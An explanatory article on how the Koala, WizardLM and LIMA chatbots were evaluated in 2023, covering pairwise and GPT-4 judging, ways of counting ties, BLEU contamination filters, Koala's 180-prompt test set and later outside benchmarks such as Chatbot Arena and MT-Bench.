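# The Koala, WizardLM and LIMA test sets: chatbots measured on their developers' own prompts

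## How new chatbots were compared in early 2023

Koala, WizardLM and LIMA are chat models that three research groups released in April and May 2023. All three are based on LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had published that February. Each group tested its model mainly on prompts (user inputs) that it had collected or written itself: 180 for Koala, 218 for WizardLM and 300 for LIMA. A model tends to do best on prompts that resemble its training data, and a group that gathers both its training and test prompts may well gather similar ones. How much this explains the three models' results depends on how researchers scored chatbots at the time.

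### Instruction tuning and imitation data

A language model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant because it just continues text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. It listed "increasing the money supply" three times, with small additions. This is usually fixed with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts with good answers, teaching it to predict each answer from its prompt. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) write in *How Far Can Camels Go?* that instruction tuning needs a strong pretrained model and a varied set of examples.

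LLaMA supplied the base model. Meta's researchers had trained it only on public data, and according to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size. Good answers to train it on were harder to get because having people write them was slow and expensive. Many groups therefore used answers written by a stronger model such as ChatGPT, known as imitation data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) count Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala among the attempts to broadly imitate a commercial model.

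Alpaca appeared in March 2023. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues adapted the method of *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 samples from 175 tasks written by people and had it produce more. This gave them 52,000 prompts with answers for less than $500, and tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost less than $100. Vicuna followed at the end of the month. LMSYS, a team from several universities, tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT (*Vicuna*, 2023). In the versions of the two datasets that Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured, the ShareGPT answers are on average more than five times as long as Alpaca's.

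*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), *WizardLM* (2023) and *LIMA* (2023) all used Alpaca as a baseline for comparison. *Koala* also used ChatGPT, *WizardLM* used Vicuna and ChatGPT, and *LIMA* used several other models. They did not all use the same version of Alpaca, though. The WizardLM group replaced the text-davinci-003 answers in Alpaca's training data with ChatGPT's to make the comparison fairer, and the LIMA study used a version with 65 billion parameters, while Stanford's original has 7 billion.

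### Judging answers that have no key

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters with an answer key. This doesn't work for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the requests Zheng and colleagues use, because thousands of different posts would be acceptable. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can give a good post a low score because it uses different words.

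In Self-Instruct, the researchers graded answers themselves on a four-step scale, since ordinary crowd workers could not check a computer program or a formula in logic. Most groups in 2023 chose pairwise comparison instead. A rater sees one prompt and two models' answers, without the models' names, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Geng and colleagues hired about 100 people for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

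Such raters are easily swayed by style and length. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models copy ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much better than its accuracy, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss the errors. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test from later in 2023, a single human rater agrees with the majority preference of crowd workers 65.7% of the time, while a rule that always picks the longer answer does so 62.2% of the time. This is a reason to be wary of any victory over Alpaca, whose answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's, as its developers noted.

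The alternative was a model judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, which compared two answers to the same prompt. According to the same documentation, a thousand judgements cost $300 from people and $13.60 from GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures for first answers were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. Agreement was weakest when the models being compared were similar in quality, which is when a judge is most needed.

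When the researchers gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it returned the same verdict only 65% of the time. To address this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the verdict held, and a tie otherwise. GPT-4 also made mistakes when marking elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately.

A pairwise comparison by either kind of judge shows which answer was better, but not whether it was good. Partly for this reason, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) proposed absolute ratings on several separate dimensions. The methods described here are those of 2023. According to *FairJudge* (2026), model judges are now a practical standard for evaluating models, alongside benchmarks of human preference, and more recent model judges grade against explicit written rubrics.

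### Three ways to count a tie

Ties can change the headline result. Suppose raters compare a new model with a rival on 100 prompts, and they prefer the new model 35 times, prefer the rival 40 times and declare 25 ties.

| Way of counting | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate (wins only) | 35% | 40% |
| Win-or-tie rate (wins plus ties) | 60% | 65% |
| Win rate with ties counted as half | 47.5% | 52.5% |

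The new model lost, but each row supports a different accurate description of the result. A critic could use the first row to write that raters preferred the new model on barely a third of prompts. Its developers could use the second to write that it was as good as or better than its rival on 60%. The third row shows it slightly behind.

The two models' figures add up to 100% only in the last row, so 50% means equality only there. A win rate needs the loss rate beside it, because 35% would be a clear victory if the rival had won 20%. A win-or-tie rate above 50% shows very little, since both models have one here. These measures differ more when a study produces more ties, whether from undecided raters or from a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers.

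### The percent-of-ChatGPT score

Vicuna's developers popularized a different kind of score. They showed GPT-4 two answers together and had it mark each out of ten, then added up each model's marks over all prompts and divided one total by the other. Suppose ChatGPT gets 9, 8 and 9 on three prompts, for a total of 26, and a new model gets 8, 7 and 8, for a total of 23. The new model's score is 23/26, or 88% of ChatGPT's, even though it lost on every prompt.

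Scores out of ten measure how far apart two answers are, but a judge that gives most fluent answers a 7 or more leaves little room for better answers to score higher. A win rate counts only which answer is better, not by how much. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, which gave the announced 92%. On the same questions, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer better than or equal to ChatGPT's only 45% of the time, so ChatGPT had the better answer on 55%. Total scores can also make much weaker models look close. Compared with Vicuna, untuned LLaMA earned 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74% of its total, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions.

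A chatbot's total score also depended on its opponent. On the same 80 questions, Vicuna received 638 points when paired with ChatGPT and 704 when paired with Alpaca, so a percentage from one pairing does not apply to another. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to its headline claim, but the WizardLM group still adopted the procedure for its own automatic evaluation.

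### The prompt sets already in use

Two small collections of prompts were in common use when the Koala group began testing. The older is the Self-Instruct set, which has 252 prompts. Some of the Self-Instruct researchers listed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote prompts for each. One prompt is to write a ticket in Jira, a project-tracking tool, about a new employee's first days. Another is to give the web design code for a colour from its description.

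Alpaca's developers used this set for their own test. Five student authors compared Alpaca blind with text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Geng and colleagues reused the prompts from that test, which they describe as 180 prompts drawn from Self-Instruct, and called them the "Alpaca test set". The name can mislead because Alpaca's developers did not write the prompts, but it is apt in that Geng and colleagues regard them as typical of Alpaca's training data. The 175 seed tasks for that data came from the Self-Instruct authors and their labmates, and the test prompts came from some of the same authors.

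LMSYS, which developed Vicuna, thought the Self-Instruct prompts were too easy to separate the best chatbots. It had GPT-4 write harder questions in eight categories, including role-play, coding and rough numerical estimates, and selected ten from each. GPT-4 also graded the answers to these 80 questions. Since LMSYS had chosen the questions for its own chatbot, the practice of testing a chatbot on its developers' own prompts was established before Koala, WizardLM or LIMA appeared.

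### Held-out prompts and home advantage

Researchers call a test prompt held-out when they have kept it out of training. This guards against a model repeating a memorised answer, but the prompt may still resemble those the model was trained on.

The Self-Instruct data show that a test prompt can resemble a training prompt without sharing its wording. One generated training prompt reads "Describe your favorite video game using only verbs", with *The Legend of Zelda* supplied as input. One of the 252 test prompts reads "Create alliterations by finding synonyms for words in the given sentence", followed by a sentence about David and his hat. The two have almost no words in common, so a search for copies would not connect them. But both are short instructions for a word game, with the material supplied separately, and a model trained on thousands of such exercises is well prepared for the second.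 Wang, Kordi and colleagues measured the word overlap between their 175 starting tasks and the closest test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.34 for their own 252 prompts and 0.21 for a separate collection of academic language tasks.

Overlap filters mainly remove test prompts that copy training examples. Koala's developers removed any test query that scored above 20% against a training example on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. In a similar collection of ChatGPT conversations assembled by Gudibande and colleagues, the closest match to a user query scored only 8% on average. Most queries from such a collection would therefore pass the filter when checked against the rest of it, so a test prompt can pass and still be the same kind of prompt the model was trained on.

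Home advantage here means how much larger a model's lead is on its own developers' prompts than on other people's. In human judgements, WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points above Vicuna's on the WizardLM prompts and 3.8 points above it on Vicuna's prompts, a difference of 8.6 points. Because the second set came from Vicuna's developers, the difference may combine a benefit to WizardLM on one set with a benefit to Vicuna on the other. A neutral third set would help to separate the two. Some of the difference may also be chance, because there were so few prompts.

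### Three outside evaluations

An outside evaluation uses prompts and scoring from people other than the model's developers. Three such evaluations appear repeatedly in the later history of Koala, WizardLM and LIMA.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models their own questions and vote for the better answer before learning which models they were. A model's ranking reflects how often visitors preferred its answers to its opponents'.

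MT-Bench has 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 marks every answer out of ten, and a chatbot's score is the average over all 160 answers. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 2.6, Vicuna of the same size scored 6.4, and GPT-4 itself scored 9.0.

AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled in *AlpacaFarm* from five public test sets, including all 252 Self-Instruct prompts, Vicuna's 80 and 156 from Koala. In the original version, GPT-4 compares each of the new model's answers with one from text-davinci-003. The score is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picks the new model's answer, with identical answers counted as half, so 50% means equality with text-davinci-003.

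Whether an evaluation counts as outside depends on whose model is being tested. The team behind Vicuna created Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, and the team behind Alpaca assembled AlpacaEval's prompts. All three are outside evaluations for WizardLM and LIMA. AlpacaEval is only partly an outside evaluation for Koala, because it includes some of Koala's own test prompts.

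## Koala: 180 queries that users had posted online

Koala is a 13-billion-parameter chat model from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. Its developers wanted to know whether well-chosen training data could bring a small open model close to ChatGPT. They looked for conversations between people and strong chatbots to train Koala on, and later tested it on similar material.

### Seven sources of training data

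Geng and colleagues used only data that was already public. They collected about 60,000 conversations from ShareGPT, removed repeated user queries and non-English conversations, and kept about 30,000. The rest of their data came from six datasets by other groups.

| Source | Contents | Examples (approx.) | In Koala-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted | 30,000 | Yes |
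| HC3 | Questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT | 87,000 | Yes |
| Alpaca | Generated instructions with answers from text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | No |
| Open Instruction Generalist (three parts) | School arithmetic, songs based on poems, dialogue from scripts and books | 30,000 | No |
| Anthropic HH | Pairs of chatbot answers, with the one people preferred | 160,000 | No |
| OpenAI WebGPT | Pairs of answers to a question, with human ratings | 20,000 | No |
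| OpenAI summarization | Pairs of summaries, with the better one marked | 93,000 | No |

The last three datasets include answers that people had rejected, and Geng and colleagues used these too. They attached a phrase such as "a helpful answer" to each preferred answer and "an unhelpful answer" to each rejected one, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart. When they tested the model, they always gave it the positive phrase. Training took six hours on one server with eight graphics processors, which would cost less than $100 at typical cloud prices.

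The developers trained two versions. Koala-Distill used only ShareGPT and HC3, about 117,000 examples that they called distillation data, meaning data intended to pass on ChatGPT's abilities. Koala-All used all the data, about 472,000 examples. By the developers' own counts, the additional data has three times as many examples as the distillation data, though they describe it as twice the size.

The name "Koala-Distill" is also a little misleading, because about half of Koala-Distill's examples were human answers. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), which introduced HC3, reports that the dataset's English part has 58,546 answers from people and 26,903 from ChatGPT, and Koala's developers used both kinds. ChatGPT's share of the text was probably larger than its share of the examples, because a ShareGPT example is a whole conversation and an HC3 example is one question and one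 answer.

### Building the test set

Geng and colleagues built the test set from queries that real users had posted online. They used the BLEU filter mentioned earlier, with its cut-off of 20%, to remove queries that were too close to a training example. They also removed coding prompts and non-English prompts, because the crowd workers who would compare the answers could not check those reliably. This left 180 queries, as many as in the Alpaca test set.

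The copy on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, is called *Koala-test-set* and comes from the repository of Arnav Gudibande, one of Koala's developers. The prompts are much less tidy than the Self-Instruct ones. One user asks "is a bannana a fruit or a herb" and another types "convert December 21 · 1:00 – 1:50pm pacific to asia/taipei time". The shortest prompt in the file is an instruction to write "Test", while the longest contain entire essays, news articles or video transcripts. Many users want marketing copy, business plans or help with coursework.

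Geng and colleagues do not name the websites they took the queries from, but at least part of the test set very likely came from ShareGPT, as did 30,000 of the training examples. Thirteen of the 180 prompts begin with a stray counter such as "2 / 2" or "4 / 4". Hugging Face's *clean sharegpt*, a copy of a script for cleaning up ShareGPT pages, deletes this kind of counter from the start of a message. One prompt greets GPT-3 by name, and another includes the date 12 March 2023, a few weeks before Koala's release.

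Other prompts look as if they came from somewhere else. "Why do people give Reddit Gold to admins?" reads like a forum question. A few arithmetic problems make little sense. In one, Marley has $20 at the age of 21 and will get $3 from her parents when she marries, and the user asks how much she has at 22 without giving a wedding date.

### What the BLEU filter removes

BLEU comes from machine translation, where researchers use it to compare a program's translation with a human one. In the standard version, p₁ is the share of single words in the test query that also occur in the training example, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is

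BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the query is at least as long as the example and smaller if it is shorter. If any of the four shares is zero, the whole score is zero, although some software substitutes a small number.

One of the Koala prompts is "Write a snoopdogg rap explaining how to not commit a warcrime". The table compares it with three invented training prompts of the same length, so the brevity penalty has no effect.

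| Invented training prompt | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a snoopdogg rap explaining how to not commit a robbery | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 89% |
| Write a short speech explaining how to not commit tax fraud | 7/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 40% |
| Write an Eminem song that teaches children to brush their teeth | 2/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the robbery rap were in the training data, the filter would rightly remove the test prompt as a near-copy. The filter would also remove the prompt if the training data contained the tax fraud speech, which doesn't involve a rapper but shares five consecutive words with the prompt. The Eminem song would not trigger the filter, even though it is the same kind of request, for plain advice in a famous rapper's style.

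A 20% threshold removes more prompts when their wording varies less. Gudibande and colleagues found that the closest match to a prompt averaged 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of academic language tasks, compared with 8% in ChatGPT conversations. The threshold would remove most prompts from a collection like Super-NaturalInstructions.

Filters of this type miss many training examples that pose the same task as a test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for reworded versions of questions from two programming benchmarks. A standard filter that looks for shared sequences of 13 words removed 6.1% of the matches they found for one benchmark and 0.1% for the other. They also trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a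 reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions, and by about as much on the half that the models had not seen in any form.

However, when the same researchers trained on the most similar texts that did not pose the same task as the MuSR questions, accuracy barely changed. The Eminem song resembles the war crime rap in this looser way, so having trained on it might help only a little.

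Unlike MuSR, which has right answers, the Koala study depended on what raters liked. A model can do better with raters if it has learned how long an answer to a casual request should be, what tone to take and when to use a list. Gudibande and colleagues found that where ChatGPT answers with a list, untuned LLaMA does so 13% of the time, and LLaMA trained on their largest set of ChatGPT answers does so 81% of the time. A model can learn such habits from conversations that share no task with the test.

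### The crowd study of April 2023

About 100 crowd workers compared Koala-All's answers with those of Alpaca, ChatGPT and Koala-Distill in blind pairs, on both the Alpaca and Koala test sets. They judged quality and correctness.

On the Alpaca set, Koala-All and Alpaca did about equally well. On the Koala set, raters preferred Koala-All in nearly half of the cases and found it better or equal in 70%, so they preferred Alpaca in 30% and called a little over 20% ties. If a tie counts as half a win, Koala-All's score is just under 60%.

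Geng and colleagues report that Koala tied or beat ChatGPT in over half of the cases. Because this figure includes ties, ChatGPT may still have won more comparisons than Koala.

Koala-Distill did slightly better than Koala-All on both test sets, although the developers warn that the difference might not be significant. They had made Koala-All their main model because they expected the larger dataset to help. To their credit, they did not pick the version that happened to score best.

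Geng and colleagues do not give the size of the Alpaca model they used. If it was the one that Taori and colleagues released, which has 7 billion parameters to Koala's 13 billion, some of Koala's lead may be due to size. But a larger model should have an edge on both test sets, and Koala-All led on only one.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

Geng and colleagues raised the main objection to their result themselves. They wrote that Koala's lead on its own test set was "perhaps not surprising", because the conversational prompts there are closer to Koala's training data. The results support this explanation, since with the same models and pool of raters, Alpaca was level with Koala on the other test set and clearly behind on Koala's.

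Koala-All had trained on all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples. These made up 11% of its training examples, while ShareGPT conversations made up only 6%. Since Koala-All had trained on both kinds of prompt and Alpaca on only one, the even result on the Alpaca set is weak evidence of how Koala-All handles unfamiliar prompts. It is better evidence about Alpaca, which kept up with Koala-All on familiar prompts but fell behind on unfamiliar ones.

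Koala-Distill did slightly better than Koala-All on the Alpaca test set, although only Koala-All had been trained on Alpaca's examples. This suggests that familiarity with the prompts was not the only factor.

One possible explanation is that the answers in the training data matter as well as the prompts. Alpaca's examples have short answers from text-davinci-003. Training on them may make a model's own answers shorter, and crowd workers tend to prefer longer ones. This is hard to confirm because Koala-All was also trained on some 300,000 other examples, many with answers that people had rejected.

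The same difficulty affects the main result. Koala's training on ShareGPT included both conversational prompts to practice on and ChatGPT's long, orderly answers to copy, and either could have pleased the raters. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the ShareGPT queries with answers from text-davinci-003, and the study had no such model.

The prompts probably made some difference, though. If Koala-All had beaten Alpaca on the Koala set mainly because of its answers, it should have won on the Alpaca set too, and it did not. The prompts may have mattered because a long, friendly answer is worth more to someone planning a trip to Okinawa than to someone who wants a sentence rewritten.

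### Are conversational prompts closer to real use?

The developers argue that people are likely to ask a chatbot this kind of thing, so a model that does well on these prompts should be a better assistant, even though its training data looked similar. Training a model on what its users will ask is sensible, and testing it on the same kind of request is fair, but the argument depends on whether the 180 prompts reflect real use.

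Some evidence in favour came a few weeks later, when LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) published its first ranking, based on votes from 24 April to 1 May by visitors who had asked their own questions. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Koala had 1082 points and a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca had 1008. That 74-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 60% for Koala, counting ties as half, which is almost the same as on the Koala test set. The two were level on the Alpaca test set, so it would have been a worse guide to these visitors' preferences.

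This match is only limited evidence. The ratings come from one week of votes, including votes on comparisons with other models, and people who visit a website to compare chatbots may not ask what ordinary users ask. Still, the Koala result against Alpaca does not seem to be due only to the developers' choice of prompts.

The exclusions also made the test set less representative of real use. When Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 random ShareGPT queries by hand, 16% were about coding and 14% were not in English. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that the exclusions removed around 30% of what people asked. A few technical questions remained, such as "explain TypeScript and Duck Typing", but hardly any requests to write code.

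People also choose which queries they post, and a request for a rap about war crimes is more fun to share than one for a routine email. Each test prompt stands alone, so the test did not measure how well Koala follows up on its own answers, even though the ShareGPT conversations it learned from go back and forth.

Answers to realistic prompts were also harder for the raters to judge. Geng and colleagues removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not check the answers. They kept a request for better medication for a 63-year-old man with diabetes and kidney disease, a request to explain the findings of a brain scan, and a question about eligibility for an American work visa, although most crowd workers cannot check those answers either.

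One user asks for an executive summary of a company's website and gives only the address. A model that cannot open web pages should say so, but a hurried rater may find an invented summary more helpful. The developers warned that Koala states falsehoods very confidently. This matters most in the comparison with ChatGPT, which Koala resembled in style but not in knowledge. Members of the group judged such models much more harshly after a second study in May, which used 255 prompts.

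## Koala retested by its own authors and by outsiders

In May 2023, less than two months after Koala's release, all seven of its authors and one new colleague published a much more pessimistic study. They trained new models in a similar way and again paid crowd workers to compare the answers with ChatGPT's, but they also gave the models tests with answer keys. The crowd workers found most of the answers as good as ChatGPT's, but the tests showed almost no improvement over untuned LLaMA.

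The same people chose the prompts for this retest, under the same rules as in April, so it was not independent. By then, outsiders were also testing Koala on prompts its developers had not helped choose.

### The follow-up study

Gudibande and colleagues concluded in their preprint that imitating a stronger model is "a false promise". The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), adds tests of arithmetic and summarization. In this milder version, they accept that imitation can teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic answers.

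Their base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their main training data combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3 and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform. They left out HC3's human answers and the instruction datasets that had gone into Koala-All, so these models closely resemble the April Koala but are not identical to it. To see whether more imitation data brings a model closer to ChatGPT, they varied the amount from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

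In the crowd study, 71 workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's in blind pairs. Three workers rated each pair and the majority decided. The ratings cost about $5,000. GPT-4 then compared answers to the same prompts.

### How the 180 and 255 prompts are related

The new crowd study used 255 held-out prompts, which the researchers filtered as they had for Koala. The conference version gives a repository called koala-test-set as the source of the test set, whereas the preprint linked to a dataset called koala-eval.

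The copy of koala-test-set on Hugging Face has only 180 prompts, the same number as the April set, so it is very likely that set. The 255 prompts probably include most or all of these, but Gudibande and colleagues do not explain where the other 75 came from.

They may have collected more queries, or the same pool may have yielded more prompts the second time. The new training data no longer included Alpaca's examples or several other datasets, so some queries that had failed the BLEU filter in April could have passed in May. Either way, the 255 prompts are the same kind of material as before, and a good result on them is weak evidence of how the models would do on other people's prompts.

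### High ratings and flat test scores

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but larger base models kept improving them.

GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but were lower. Judging from the scales of the charts, GPT-4 rated at most about half of the answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That is around 20 percentage points below the crowd workers' share, a larger gap than the researchers suggest when they describe GPT-4's preference for ChatGPT as slightly stronger.

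The researchers then turned to four tests with answer keys:

- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects.
- Natural Questions has factual questions that people typed into Google.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.
- GSM8K has mathematics word problems at school level.

On all four, training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations left accuracy equal to or below that of untuned LLaMA, and adding more conversations did not help. Larger base models did better throughout, so the researchers argued that open models needed better pretraining more than they needed additional ChatGPT answers. However, the smallest model, GPT-2, differs from LLaMA in pretraining data as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

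For two tasks, they also trained models on ChatGPT answers to prompts that closely resembled the test. For Natural Questions, they took ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, such as "name of the bird in the lion king" with the answer "Zazu", and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. For summarization, they used ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 online posts and tested the model on news articles. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The summarization score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

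| Model | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no imitation data | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA with broad imitation data | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA with targeted imitation data | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Targeted training on 6,000 short examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on Natural Questions. Broad training on more than ten times as many examples lowered LLaMA's score by 5 points. Both sets of examples came from ChatGPT, so this is good evidence that a model's score can depend heavily on how closely its training examples resemble the test. This matters for the April study because Koala's training data resembled one of the two prompt sets much more than Alpaca's did.

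But some of the 12-point difference may come from the form of the answers. A Natural Questions answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. The targeted examples trained the model to reply in a few words, while the ShareGPT conversations trained it to write paragraphs. The test instructions asked for one or two words, but a model trained on long answers may not follow them. The 5-point loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with this kind of benchmark.

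The summarization results also complicate the claim that broad imitation doesn't help. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 22.1 to 28.7, which closed more than a third of its gap with ChatGPT and nearly matched the 29.2 it reached with the targeted summaries. The researchers call these improvements slight, but the smaller model's gain seems larger than that.

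### Style mistaken for accuracy

The researchers measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form, to help explain why raters were so much more impressed than the test scores warranted. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time and compared its two answers. This gives a rough upper limit on the resemblance, since even ChatGPT does not always format its answers to the same prompt in the same way.

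| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list where ChatGPT's has one | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT's has one | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 (share of all answers) | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

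By the end of training, the imitation models were almost as similar to ChatGPT in these respects as ChatGPT was to itself. Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens. This fits the crowd ratings, which also levelled off early, although the use of lists kept rising afterwards.

The researchers' main example is the question "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?" Both are methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts a program's behaviour using the rewards it collected, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Actor-critic methods make learning steadier by adding a second component, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT's answer explains this in an introduction, a three-point list and a summary.

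The imitation model's answer also has an introduction, a list and a summary, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate. According to the answer, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it doesn't need a critic. The answer also has actor-critic methods learning "the policy and actor simultaneously", but the actor is the policy. Someone who has never studied the subject would see two equally tidy answers and could reasonably call it a tie.

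This account is convincing for questions that have a right answer, but many prompts in such a set don't have one, so it is less clear how much of the 70% it explains. In the researchers' hand-sorted sample of ShareGPT queries, 31% asked for a piece of writing and 16% were general questions. If the test prompts had a similar mix before coding and non-English queries were removed, nearly half of those left would be writing requests and about a quarter general questions. One of the 180 prompts asks for the first act of a Shakespearean play about a porcupine called Prickles who wants to be a seamstress. A response to that prompt has little to get wrong, so a rater who prefers the livelier version has not been fooled.

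The ratings may have been high because raters missed errors, or because the prompts mostly called for things the models had really learned to do. The study doesn't show which. To separate them, experts could have marked the same answers again, or the same crowd workers could have judged answers to prompts from a very different source. The researchers recommended bringing in experts and writing harder prompts for future studies.

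### What the exclusions did to the comparison

Leaving out coding prompts also removed a subject in which models like Koala are weak. In human comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, a similar model, had a win rate of 47.5% on humanities questions, 36.9% on coding and 18.0% on mathematics.

Excluding other languages had a similar effect. When LMSYS split the Chatbot Arena votes by language in May 2023, Koala did worse outside English. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) attributes this to Koala's training data.

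Specialist questions written in plain English remained in the test set, such as why a bank can't use cash as capital to absorb losses. A crowd worker could easily mistake a fluent but wrong answer to one of these for a correct one.

All this probably helped Koala more against ChatGPT than against Alpaca. ChatGPT makes fewer factual errors, but that advantage shrinks when raters can't see the errors. Koala and Alpaca are both built on LLaMA and have similar factual gaps, so neither gains much over the other when errors go unnoticed.

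### Koala's results in outside tests

The table below compares Koala with two other 13-billion-parameter models and ChatGPT in tests run by LMSYS. The figures come from LMSYS's first Arena ranking, the May update and *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The ChatGPT column refers to GPT-3.5-turbo, the version OpenAI offered to developers.

| Test | Koala | Alpaca | Vicuna | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
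| Arena rating, votes to 1 May 2023 | 1082 | 1008 | 1169 | – |
| Arena rating, votes to 8 May 2023 | 1022 | 904 | 1083 | 1155 |
| Arena rating, votes to 19 June 2023 | 992 | 930 | 1061 | 1130 |
| MT-Bench, June 2023 (out of 10) | 5.35 | 4.53 | 6.39 | 7.94 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (% correct) | 44.7 | 48.1 | 52.1 | 70.0 |

LMSYS explains that all the open models lost Arena points when stronger commercial models joined and began beating them, so Koala's falling rating does not mean that it got worse. The gaps between models are more informative. Koala led Alpaca by 118 points in early May and by 62 in June. The lead was still 62 points in Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), where Koala had 960 points and Alpaca 898. With a 62-point lead, Koala would be expected to score about 59% against Alpaca, counting ties as half.

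ChatGPT was 133 points ahead of Koala in early May and 138 ahead in June, which gives Koala expected scores of about 32% and 31%. In April, crowd workers had found Koala equal to or better than ChatGPT in over half of the cases. Both results can be true if enough comparisons were ties. A tie counts as half a win, so if a fifth of the comparisons were ties, a score of 32% would mean that Koala won 22% and won or tied 42%. For that rate to exceed 50%, more than 36% of the comparisons would have to be ties. In the April comparison with Alpaca, only a little over 20% were ties.

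Koala's score of 32% cannot match the 70% from the follow-up study, because it would allow ties in at most 64% of comparisons even if Koala never won. The follow-up models differed slightly from Koala, but they were similar enough that the gap suggests Arena visitors were much harder to please than the crowd workers, or asked harder questions.

When LMSYS launched the Arena, it thanked Eric Wallace, one of Koala's authors, for discussions. But visitors wrote the prompts and voted blind, so this connection probably didn't affect Koala's rating.

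Koala did much worse on MT-Bench's follow-up questions than on its opening ones, a weakness that Koala's own test set could not show. Its average score fell from 6.08 to 4.63, while ChatGPT's fell only from 8.08 to 7.81, so ChatGPT's lead grew from 2 points to more than 3. A user who asked Koala for a travel plan and then asked for changes would have been more disappointed than its results on single prompts suggest.

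AlpacaEval's evidence is more indirect because the short ranking in its documentation does not include Koala. It lists ChatGPT at 86.1%, Vicuna at 70.4% and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca at 26.5%. Alpaca was evidently easy to beat, at least with a judge that favors long answers. AlpacaEval's website warns about this preference and adds that most prompts are simple.

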